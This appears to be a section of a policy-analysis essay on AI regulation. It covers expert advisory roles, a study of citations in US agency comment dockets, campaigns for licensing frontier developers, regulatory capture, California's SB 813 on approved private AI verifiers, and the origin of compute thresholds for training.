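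The scientific assessment that began at Bletchley Park has a stricter remit. Its preliminary edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), did not comment on which policies would be appropriate responses to the risks. It stated that policymakers must balance the opportunities against the risks and judge how cautious to be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, and his writing team had full discretion over the content.

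In Pielke's terms this is mainly science arbitration, because the authors ask what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well existing ways of managing those risks work. They come closer to brokering in the chapter on risk management, which covers measures ranging from companies' own safety frameworks and incident reporting to preparing society to absorb harm. They conclude that several layers of protection work better than one, which is a finding about safeguards but also supports combining measures.

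The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The term doesn't imply that governments should act early or wait, and campaigners disagree sharply about how much evidence a law needs.

The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 report, which, as a footnote acknowledges, also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that scientific uncertainty is greatest there and that a separate UN panel can cover the broader effects. Those are reasonable grounds for dividing the work, but the critics who complained in 2023 that speculative catastrophes were drawing attention away from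 discrimination would have reason to object. A minister who reads only this assessment will learn a good deal about cyberattacks and biological weapons but will find no section on bias, even though nobody has recommended that she ignore it.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) is the published version of the Stanford comparison of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing that Daniel Ho worked on. It starts from the premise that people who propose AI rules often lack either legal or technical knowledge, so computer scientists suggest technical fixes that may be illegal and lawyers suggest rules that may be technically impossible.

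*AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the work, summarizes the comparison's assessment of licensing. A licensing system would need its own agency, criteria for who must apply and standards for evaluating models before they reach the market, all of which would take months or years to set up. The system might also backfire, because the burden would fall hardest on developers with few resources. That could hold back useful safety research and give a few rich companies more market power.

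An opponent of licensing could stop there. A legislator who heard only from opponents would then miss that the brief says many of the same concerns apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. Guha and colleagues do end with concrete recommendations, so the brief is more than a list. They advise designing rules with feasibility in mind, which leaves plenty of room to disagree about which rule to adopt.

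### Who writes the menu

All three works leave something out, as any such work must. Pielke's favourite example of an honest broker is a travel website, which shows people possible destinations without recommending one. But someone still has to decide which hotels the site lists and which appear at the top.

How policy tools rank also depends on the standard used to compare them. Guha and colleagues judge four tools by feasibility, which tends to favour rules that existing agencies could run. Someone who thinks the danger is extreme may care more about how much each tool would reduce it, and could rank the four differently. The list leaves out liability and bans, so a legislator who took it for the full set of options would not consider either.

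Jasanoff makes a broader version of this objection. In her view, collecting and organising information involves values, so the people who do it should be accountable to the public. She also disputes the line between the tornado and the abortion debate, because new knowledge moves questions from one side to the other. Burning a lot of fuel, for example, looked like a private lifestyle choice until climate science gave people reasons to see it as harmful. If the line keeps moving, an expert cannot rely on a fixed classification of questions to choose her role.

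Jasanoff's review also challenges the idea that experts serve the public best by widening the range of options. In 1984 Britain's Warnock Commission recommended allowing regulated research only on human embryos up to 14 days old. The limit gave people who disagreed deeply about embryos a rule they could accept. An expert body had narrowed the options, and she thinks science and the public were both better off.

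Pielke concedes part of this in a later summary of his framework. He accepts that everyone has biases and that hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy, which makes it very difficult for one person to act as an honest broker. He proposes giving the job to committees, ideally "legitimate, authoritative bodies" with good connections to policymakers.

A committee helps with the bias of a single author, since members who favour different rules can each insist that the report include theirs. Reviewers of the International AI Safety Report came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. But a balanced membership cannot correct a narrow assignment. For example, a panel set up to study emerging risks will not write a chapter on copyright. Officials who appoint an expert group, as California's governor did after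 vetoing an AI bill in 2024, shape its advice before it meets. Pielke himself warns that authoritative advisory bodies sometimes slide into advocacy.

Jasanoff doesn't reject expert committees either. She sees great value in them if their membership is balanced and represents people fairly. She also asks advisers to disclose the limits of what they know, and the two are close on that point.

The objection succeeds against anyone who claims to offer a complete and neutral menu of policy options, but it doesn't show that all menus are equally narrow. A legislator can check whether a menu discloses what it leaves out, whether it gives the drawbacks as well as the benefits of every option, and whether supporters of a rule would accept its description of that rule. The Institute for Law & AI does well on the first two criteria. A brochure that praises licensing at length and dismisses audits in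 one line would do badly on all three.

### Counting the evidence in public comments

Most evidence about these roles comes from close reading of particular documents. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington (2026) tried to detect the roles on a large scale, using the written comments that people and organisations send to US federal agencies. An agency planning a new rule generally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. Agencies can also ask for information before drafting a rule. The file for each consultation is called a *docket*.

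The team searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". They kept 40 dockets from the 208 results, choosing those that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. Ten agencies ran these dockets, which had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, reasoning that such short comments rarely contain much substance. They also dropped files without readable text and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments.

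To find the citations, they marked up 101 comments by hand, producing 4,813 passages to use as an answer key. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract the citations from the whole collection, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. About a fifth of what the model returned was wrong when checked against the answer key, and it missed between 10% and 19% of the actual citations. These errors matter less for comparing groups than for exact counts, as long as the model errs equally often for each group.

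A source counted only if the comment gave an explicit link, note or reference. If a company lawyer discussed a statute by name for two pages without a footnote, the statute would not count.

The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites, mostly by fixed rules such as whether an address ended in ".gov". When the rules could not classify a source, they used another model, Claude Opus 5, to search the web. They checked 623 of its confident answers and found 620 correct. Of the 26,540 sources they classified, 54% were websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blog posts.

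They then compared types of commenter at equal comment length. Their statistical model also allowed for repeat comments from the same organisation and for differences in the questions between dockets. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations.

| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times |
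| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times |
| Individual | 0.62 times |

For every four sources a business cited, a civil society group or a university would cite nine or ten. The difference between civil society groups and universities is too small to mean anything, since the plausible range for each runs from below 2 to about 3 times the business figure.

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Civil society groups cited every type of source more often than businesses, at two to three and a half times the rate. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited research articles about as often as individual businesses did but legal sources more than three times as often.

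Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work most, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that pattern in industry comments. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but the top 5% accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 organisations consisted of 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

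In the researchers' figures, self-citations made up 15.6% of the works that businesses cited and 40.3% of those that universities cited. This contradicts the statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. However, a larger share of businesses' self-citations went to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review (64.1%, compared with 38.5% for universities).

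In *information capture*, regulated companies gain control over a decision by flooding the regulator with technical material. Tran and colleagues find little sign that public comments alone work this way for AI, since businesses supply less documented evidence than most other commenters. The study did not measure companies' other routes to influence, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

### Whether citations reveal a role

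Tran and colleagues match the groups to Pielke's roles. They call civil society groups honest brokers, because these groups use evidence from many kinds of source, which leaves a range of options open. They call businesses issue advocates, as businesses cite less and rely mostly on websites. They place universities and government bodies closer to science arbiters, since each mainly supplies the kind of evidence it produces.

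This reading is flawed because Pielke defined the roles by how an expert affects the range of policies, while the study measures the range of sources. Suppose a campaign group cites forty sources, ten of each kind, and all forty support licensing. Its comment would count as a broker's in the study, even though it leaves the agency with one option. A small company might send three pages that fairly describe licensing, audits and liability but cite no sources, and it would look like an advocate.

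The researchers concede that their data do not record which options a comment endorses, and they describe their measures as signs of a comment's capacity to broaden the evidence. But in the same discussion they call the business pattern "clear evidence" of issue advocacy, a claim the data cannot support.

Elsewhere in the paper, they describe civil society groups more as advocates than as brokers, writing that these groups appear to be "drawing on whatever sources support their position". Mintrom similarly describes policy entrepreneurs building a body of data behind a policy they have already chosen. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would count as civil society under this scheme, presses for a particular plan of government inspection.

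Even a comment that combines research, law and government reports could draw only on the literature that one party reads. Tran and colleagues cite work by Furnas and others on congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two US parties. Only 5% of the scientific papers these bodies cited were cited by both sides.

The paper's findings on self-citation suggest a better hypothesis, that roles belong to particular organisations rather than whole sectors. Self-citation varied far more between individual organisations than between types of organisation, and civil society groups made up the largest share of the heaviest self-citers. Even this measure needs careful interpretation, because an organisation that ran the only test of a dangerous capability can cite only itself.

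A more direct test is feasible because the team has already extracted the sentences containing the citations. Readers could code which rule each sentence supports and whether the commenter ever mentions evidence against their preferred rule.

Without that, citation counts could reward stealth advocacy. A comment from an AI company carries the company's name, so any official who reads it knows that the company has an interest in the outcome. A comment that cites many sources but never states a preference might come from an honest broker, or from a group that has chosen its sources to support only one conclusion. Pielke warned about the second kind, and these measures would not distinguish it from the first.

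The study also leaves open what effect the evidence had, because many of the consultations have not produced a regulation that the researchers could examine. Work they cite on other federal rules suggests caution about assuming that comments change policy. Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide.

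## Campaigns for a single instrument: licensing developers and licensing auditors

An issue advocate narrows lawmakers' options to one preferred policy, and some of these policies attract a large following. *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation*, a 2014 paper by the social scientists Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons, describes the following behind emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Economists, consultants and think tanks developed the idea alongside businesses that hoped to profit from a market in permits. Their aims differed, but they all had a stake in the same instrument.

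### A tool with its own supporters

An *instrument constituency* is the network of people and organisations that develop, promote and maintain one policy instrument. Béland and Howlett, in *How Solutions Chase Problems* (2016), quote the original definition, which includes academics, consultants, officials, businesses and civil society groups. These members become connected by designing the instrument, explaining it to governments and helping to run it.

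Supporters are drawn to an instrument because they expect it to solve a public problem and to create positions for people like themselves. A permit market, for example, needs brokers, lawyers and someone to check the emissions. Voß and Simons write in *Instrument constituencies*, a later chapter on the concept, that experts and specialised organisations come to live for the instrument and also live off it.

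The concept helps to explain Kingdon's observation in the 1980s that a solution often exists first, and its supporters then look for a problem to attach it to. In the textbook account, officials identify a problem before looking for an answer.

Béland and Howlett trace this pattern in private pension accounts. In the early 1980s Chile's military government replaced guaranteed public pensions with individual savings accounts, whose value depends partly on investment returns. Economists who admired the change promoted it in other countries, often regardless of the problems with pensions there, and the World Bank backed the idea in 1994. José Piñera, a former Chilean minister, lobbied for the accounts in countries as different as Kazakhstan and the United States. When governments began to worry about the cost of ageing populations, supporters offered the accounts as the answer to that too.

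Members of an *advocacy coalition* share basic policy beliefs and coordinate over years, whereas members of an instrument constituency may disagree about such beliefs. In *Instrument Constituencies*, Hudson quotes Voß and Simons's explanation that a constituency's members stay together mainly because their work on the instrument has become entangled, and not necessarily because they share convictions.

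The two groups should therefore react differently if a licensing bill fails. A coalition that fears dangerous AI should be willing to try audits or liability, while a licensing constituency should keep promoting licensing and look for another problem it might solve, such as fraud or espionage.

This test is rough. Béland and Howlett chose their cases to show that constituencies exist in social policy, and make no strict causal argument about what those constituencies achieved. They also describe the American officials and academics who promoted social insurance as a constituency, then call them an epistemic community, the usual term for experts who define a problem. If specialists in the concept find the groups hard to separate, a single campaigner's motives will be even harder to identify, though what people do after a setback is easier to observe.

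### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman's well-known endorsement of licensing was part of a package of three measures. On 16 May 2023, the OpenAI chief executive told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and audits by independent experts.

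At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for narrower rules. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes her request for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Altman asked that any new law not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale.

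Two months later Anderljung and colleagues published their paper, in which they tentatively supported licences. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and others at universities and research institutes.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further in September 2023. Their one-page framework called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The framework also proposed letting people sue over harm. Congress did not enact it.

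By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that took a different approach. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme and bar them from releasing those models without taking part.

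Proposals to let the government stop a release returned to Congress in 2026, mostly without using the word "licence". The Senate draft that Stan reported in September would let the federal government block unsafe models, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend one. If the government does nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, whereas one subject only to a blocking power may go ahead unless officials notice the danger and act in time. Ro Khanna's planned penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems come closer to licensing, because someone would have to authorise systems before employees could lawfully deploy them.

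The two senators kept much the same view of the problem but changed their preferred tool from a licence to compulsory testing. They seem to have behaved more like a coalition than a constituency. Altman changed his view of the problem as well as his preferred tool. In 2023 he presented approval as protection against dangerous models, but in 2025 he judged it by its effect on a technological race, which it could only slow down.

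AI licensing also lacked supporters whose livelihoods depended on it. No AI licensing agency existed, so there were no examiners with jobs to defend and no law firms with a practice in licence applications. Licensing has such supporters in fields like medicine and aviation, where professional bodies and regulators have run it for decades. Researchers and executives who were already worried about AI borrowed the idea from these bodies, which did not lead the AI campaign themselves.

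The facial recognition clause is a partial exception, since it applied the same licence to a second problem. But one clause in a short framework is weak evidence that supporters started with licensing and then looked for problems to apply it to, and nobody built a campaign on the clause.

### Arguments for and against a licence

A licence is most valuable when the harm would be severe and impossible to undo. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons to think frontier AI could be such a case: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and capabilities can spread through theft, copying or open release. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a court cannot recall it, even if it orders the company to pay for the damage.

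Licensing also requires the developer to produce the evidence. Under liability rules, a victim must show that the developer caused the harm and broke a legal standard, but the developer holds most of the relevant records and has little reason to share them. A licence applicant does have a reason to share them, because it cannot proceed until it has satisfied the authority. With only a handful of frontier companies, the authority would receive few applications and could spend months of expert time on each.

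The main practical difficulty, which Guha and colleagues raised, is that nobody knows how to measure whether a frontier model is safe enough. Supporters can reply that a licence can certify the company's practices instead of the model. The Blumenthal-Hawley conditions take this approach, covering practices such as model testing and risk management, which inspectors know how to check. But this reply slightly weakens the case for licensing, because if the authority checks only that a company follows good procedures, inspections and fines might provide most of the benefit without holding up every release.

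Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. The cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so an authority that wants to control a dangerous capability must police more developers each year. They also warned that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of products depend on two or three approved models, one flaw can affect all of them.

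A supporter of licensing can accept the point about falling costs and still want the licence. If licensing delays the spread of a dangerous capability by two years, hospitals and software companies have two years to prepare. Whether the delay is worth the burden depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone uses it to prepare, and neither side had good evidence on these questions in 2023. The objection is much stronger against a permanent licensing system than against one meant to allow time for a specific defence.

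Suppose, using invented numbers, that a licence application costs $20 million in tests, security and legal work. That would add 2% to the bill for a company spending $1 billion to train a model, but 40% for a newcomer spending $50 million. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues more generally that compliance involves large fixed costs, which big companies can more easily afford.

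Exempting developers below a certain size, as Altman suggested, protects companies that stay small. It does less for a company trying to become a frontier developer, which faces the full cost of licensing just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Public money for testing or fees that rise with revenue could help. A licence with neither would probably reduce competition at the frontier. People who expect catastrophic harm could reasonably accept less competition, though those who think the danger is speculative would not.

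### Moral and commercial supporters

The market-entry objection raises suspicion about why a leading company would ask for a licence. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and people who stand to profit can support the same regulation, using bans on Sunday liquor sales as his example. Baptists support the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for the day. The two groups don't have to meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers have money at stake in keeping it.

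Yandle claimed that regulation lasts when both Baptists and bootleggers want it. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in June 2023, casting people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and executives who would gain from a closed market as the bootleggers.

His version fits the spring of 2023 fairly well. Researchers warned of extinction while the head of a leading company asked for a licensing requirement that his company could afford and many rivals could not. The theory fits later events less well, because licensing had both kinds of supporter and still did not become law, and two years later the most prominent supposed bootlegger was arguing against requiring approval.

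Altman may have supported licensing because it would protect OpenAI, because he was worried, or because the proposal made OpenAI look responsible and was unlikely to pass. His testimony is consistent with all three motives. Lobbying in the European Union gives some reason to doubt that self-protection explains support for licensing across the industry. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google and Microsoft, among others, pressed the EU to regulate the businesses that build on general-purpose models and to spare the companies that make them. A company that wanted licensing to keep out rival model makers would have asked the EU to regulate model makers instead.

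A rule isn't harmful just because some of its supporters have harmful motives. A ban on Sunday liquor sales might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it. But motives matter for the details, because a company that helps write a licensing law may make the application expensive in ways that do little for safety.

### Evidence on regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry comes to dominate the bodies meant to oversee it. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Capture is more likely when technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture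 doesn't require bribery. An agency that hires from five companies and depends on them for technical advice may come to see problems as those companies do.

Critics use the word "capture" for two kinds of influence. In the kind Stigler described, an industry acquires a rule and uses it, for instance to keep competitors out. An industry may also capture its regulators to avoid a rule or keep it weak. A campaign for licensing is open to complaints of the first kind, but most research on AI has found signs of the second.

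Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly about regulatory capture that would leave AI unregulated, produce weak rules or give some policy goals too much weight. Fifteen described companies influencing the agenda, and ten described influence over academic research. Interviews are a good way to find channels of influence that leave no public record, but they cannot show how often companies succeed. The 17 experts may also share assumptions, since they all study AI policy.

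In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. They drew on earlier research and ten months of weekly expert meetings to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. The mechanisms include lobbying, political donations, officials moving into company jobs and sponsorship of research. They then marked each mechanism they found in 100 articles. Twenty-five came from the group's own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early 2025.

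They counted 249 instances. The most common category was influence over knowledge and public debate, followed by evasion of existing law. Arguments that justified the companies' position appeared in 49 articles. The most frequent were the claim that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and complaints about red tape (15), both of which are arguments for less regulation. None of the 27 mechanisms specifically describes a company asking for strict rules to keep out competitors, so a count based on this list could easily miss a bootlegger.

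The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the group's own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people read each article independently. At first they marked identical mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 their choices didn't overlap. They settled their differences through discussion, which catches oversights but means another team might reach different totals.

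Some of the mechanisms also stretch the idea of capture. Birhane and colleagues count disregard for copyright or privacy law as one, although a company can break the law without influencing the people who enforce it. They say they do not measure how much capture occurs, so their study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as an estimate of the industry's power. Their call to treat capture as an emergency therefore goes further than the data alone can support.

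The licensing campaign began in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Leach read the testimony from six hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours in all, and coded it for recurring ideas about AI. Three stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators adopted them, which made stricter rules look impossible or un-American.

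Some of her evidence is persuasive. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer and slow climate change, but added that current systems couldn't do so. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

Elsewhere, the order of events gives her argument less support. To show that senators share the industry's sense of inevitability, she cites both William Dally of the chip company Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle. Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have taken the image from Dally. Both may have been repeating a cliché.

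Industry's share of the witnesses also depends on how one counts. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them solely as technology industry and three more as industry together with academia or research. Companies had a large but not overwhelming presence at the hearings.

Her account has a larger gap on licensing. Altman had proposed an agency that could withdraw a company's permission to operate, and Blumenthal put a licence in his framework, yet she concludes that neither was willing to consider rules that would slow AI or limit its developers' power. One can doubt Altman's sincerity or think the licence too weak, but an analysis of these hearings has to address the proposals. Otherwise the industry looks more uniformly opposed to regulation in 2023 than it was.

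Together, the three studies give reasonable grounds for thinking that AI companies have worked to weaken regulation, but little evidence that companies seriously pursued licensing to shut out competitors. A proper test of the bootlegger story would need to follow a licensing proposal from draft to defeat and record who lobbied for which clause, and none of the studies did this.

### Approved private regulators

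Some people who distrust a central licensing agency want the government to approve private bodies to check developers instead. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed one version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They did so because they worried that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI.

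In a *regulatory market*, the government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Each developer must buy regulation from a licensed regulator. The regulators compete on cost and ingenuity, and the government withdraws the licence of any that misses the target.

The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark relied on the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes, which works better for frequent accidents than for rare catastrophes. If a disaster is likely once in 20 years, a careless regulator can go 19 years without one.

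Hadfield had argued for approved private regulators before she applied the idea to AI. Her book *Rules for a Flat World* recommended them because it found existing legal systems too slow and costly for a global economy. In 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recommended a voluntary version of this approach, partly because a central regulator would be open to capture. Developers who opted in would receive some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

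### How California's SB 813 changed

Fathom, a non-profit organisation, took the idea to a legislature. A January 2026 analysis by California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists it as the source of SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, carried. The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Legislators then replaced its whole text, a common practice in California, with text creating a system of private AI regulators. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much the proposal changed after that.

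| Version | Who approves the private bodies | What a developer gains by using one |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Attorney General | A defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| After a committee hearing, April 2025 | Attorney General, under new regulations | A court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state AI commission | No special protection in court |
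| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence |

Under the first AI version, a developer could choose to have a model certified and in return escape liability for most injuries the model caused. The committee's analysts objected that this would remove the reason to be careful. They imagined a company that notices safety problems in its self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway, because a private body has certified the software. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family would have to prove intentional misconduct to sue either the operator or the developer. The analysts also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients.

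The liability shield brought together opponents who usually disagree. In April 2025 the bill's supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals, including academics who considered it flexible enough for a fast-changing technology. Its opponents were the California Chamber of Commerce, the industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, the trial lawyers of the Consumer Attorneys of California, and three public-interest groups, including the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. TechNet wanted the state to use established standards bodies and feared that industry would have too little say. The public-interest groups objected to losing the right to sue and to giving public authority to private bodies.

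Commercial and moral interests opposed the same bill, the reverse of Yandle's alliance. They did not want the same replacement, but each gave legislators a reason to remove something. The Senate passed the January version, with a commission and no shield, by 31 to 7, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026). The final text had neither a commission nor a shield. It cleared the legislature on 30 August, when the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

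### What the enacted law requires

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which puts its duties on the state and on auditors. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must show technical expertise, disclose their methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Developers may pay an organisation at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Designated organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding.

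The law expressly does not require anyone to use a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. If someone sues over harm, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case.

The Consumer Attorneys argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed reasonable safety standards. The enacted clause comes close to writing that argument into law. TechNet's complaint was also partly addressed, because the working groups that help identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the systems, and including them gives the companies an early chance to shape how auditors will judge them.

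SB 813 does not forbid anyone from auditing AI without a designation, so approval works more like a quality mark than a licence. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed a companion bill the same day, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

Hadfield and Clark's plan required developers to buy regulation, and the 2025 bill tried to attract them with legal protection. The enacted law does neither, so careless developers can ignore the system, though careful ones might still pay for a verifier to reassure customers or insurers. The law could become much more important if another statute made audits compulsory, because California would already have approved auditors.

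### Whether verifiers have a constituency

Advocates in this campaign kept proposing that government approve private checkers, but their reasons changed. Hadfield first proposed approved private regulators because law was slow and expensive. She and Clark then proposed them for AI because governments could not keep up with it, and others added the risk of regulatory capture. In 2025 McNerney promoted SB 813 as a way to improve safety without "endless red tape". When it was signed, his office presented it as California taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

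These reasons overlap, and all the recent ones concern the oversight of AI, so the tool has been applied to a narrower range of problems than pension accounts were. Its supporters could also say that they believe in one method that has several advantages. Even so, verifiers fit the concept better than licensing does, because their supporters kept the method when its legal form changed almost completely and did not switch to a government inspectorate when the liability shield failed.

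The campaign also sought a law that would create new positions for specialists. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and its allies doubted that any organisation in the country, except perhaps the bill's sponsor, could qualify as a certifier under the 2025 text. This was a guess by opponents and doesn't show that Fathom wanted the work, but it illustrates the sort of interest Voß and Simons had in mind, since a law that creates an expert role benefits whoever is ready to fill it.

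This constituency was still small in 2025, with one sponsor and 21 named individuals, but SB 813 may enlarge it. In Béland and Howlett's American case, the officials who ran old-age insurance became some of its most effective lobbyists and worked with outside allies to extend the same tool to hospital care. If California designates several verifiers in 2028, those organisations will have staff to pay and will depend on voluntary customers for income. They would then have a commercial reason to ask the legislature to make verification compulsory, whether or not the evidence by then shows that it makes AI safer.

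## The compute threshold and how it spread from law to law

Licensing, audits and independent verifiers each have their own supporters, but since 2023 most American bills on frontier AI have used the same threshold, 10^26 operations of training compute, to identify which developers to regulate. The European Union chose 10^25. Both thresholds became law even though nobody had shown that models become dangerous at either level.

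### Estimating training compute

A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns during training. It learns them from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, another 4 FLOP. So as a rough rule:

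training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. European law presumes that the second model carries systemic risk, but the American laws do not cover it.

For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Meta published. Meta reported in 2024 that it trained the model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens.

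Developers now do a lot of training after this first run, for example by rewarding a model for correct answers (reinforcement learning). The formula leaves out this later training, but the American definitions include it. California's S.B. 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds the compute for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages.

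Outsiders can only estimate a model's total training compute when its developer keeps the parameter and token counts secret, as most leading developers now do. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic's Mythos was not among the three, although its reported ability to find software vulnerabilities had led the White House to consider government review before release. A model missing from the list may be below the threshold, or its developer may not have disclosed enough for anyone to tell.

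### Where the numbers came from

In their July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off above which a general-purpose model might have dangerous capabilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted the figure that October. It required companies training models above the cut-off to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government.

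The order gave no reason for the number. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was roughly five times higher. The drafters seem to have meant to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among those who recommended 10^26, though this is a second-hand account.

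The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. State legislators did not copy it. S.B. 53 covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it excludes specialised biology models regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

The European threshold came out of a harder negotiation. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT changed the debate, the European Parliament asked for duties on all such models. Spain, which was chairing the talks for the member states, then suggested two tiers, with heavier duties for the most capable models.

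France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves, and a meeting on 10 November 2023 broke down over the issue. That month the three governments circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Two young model developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the rules.

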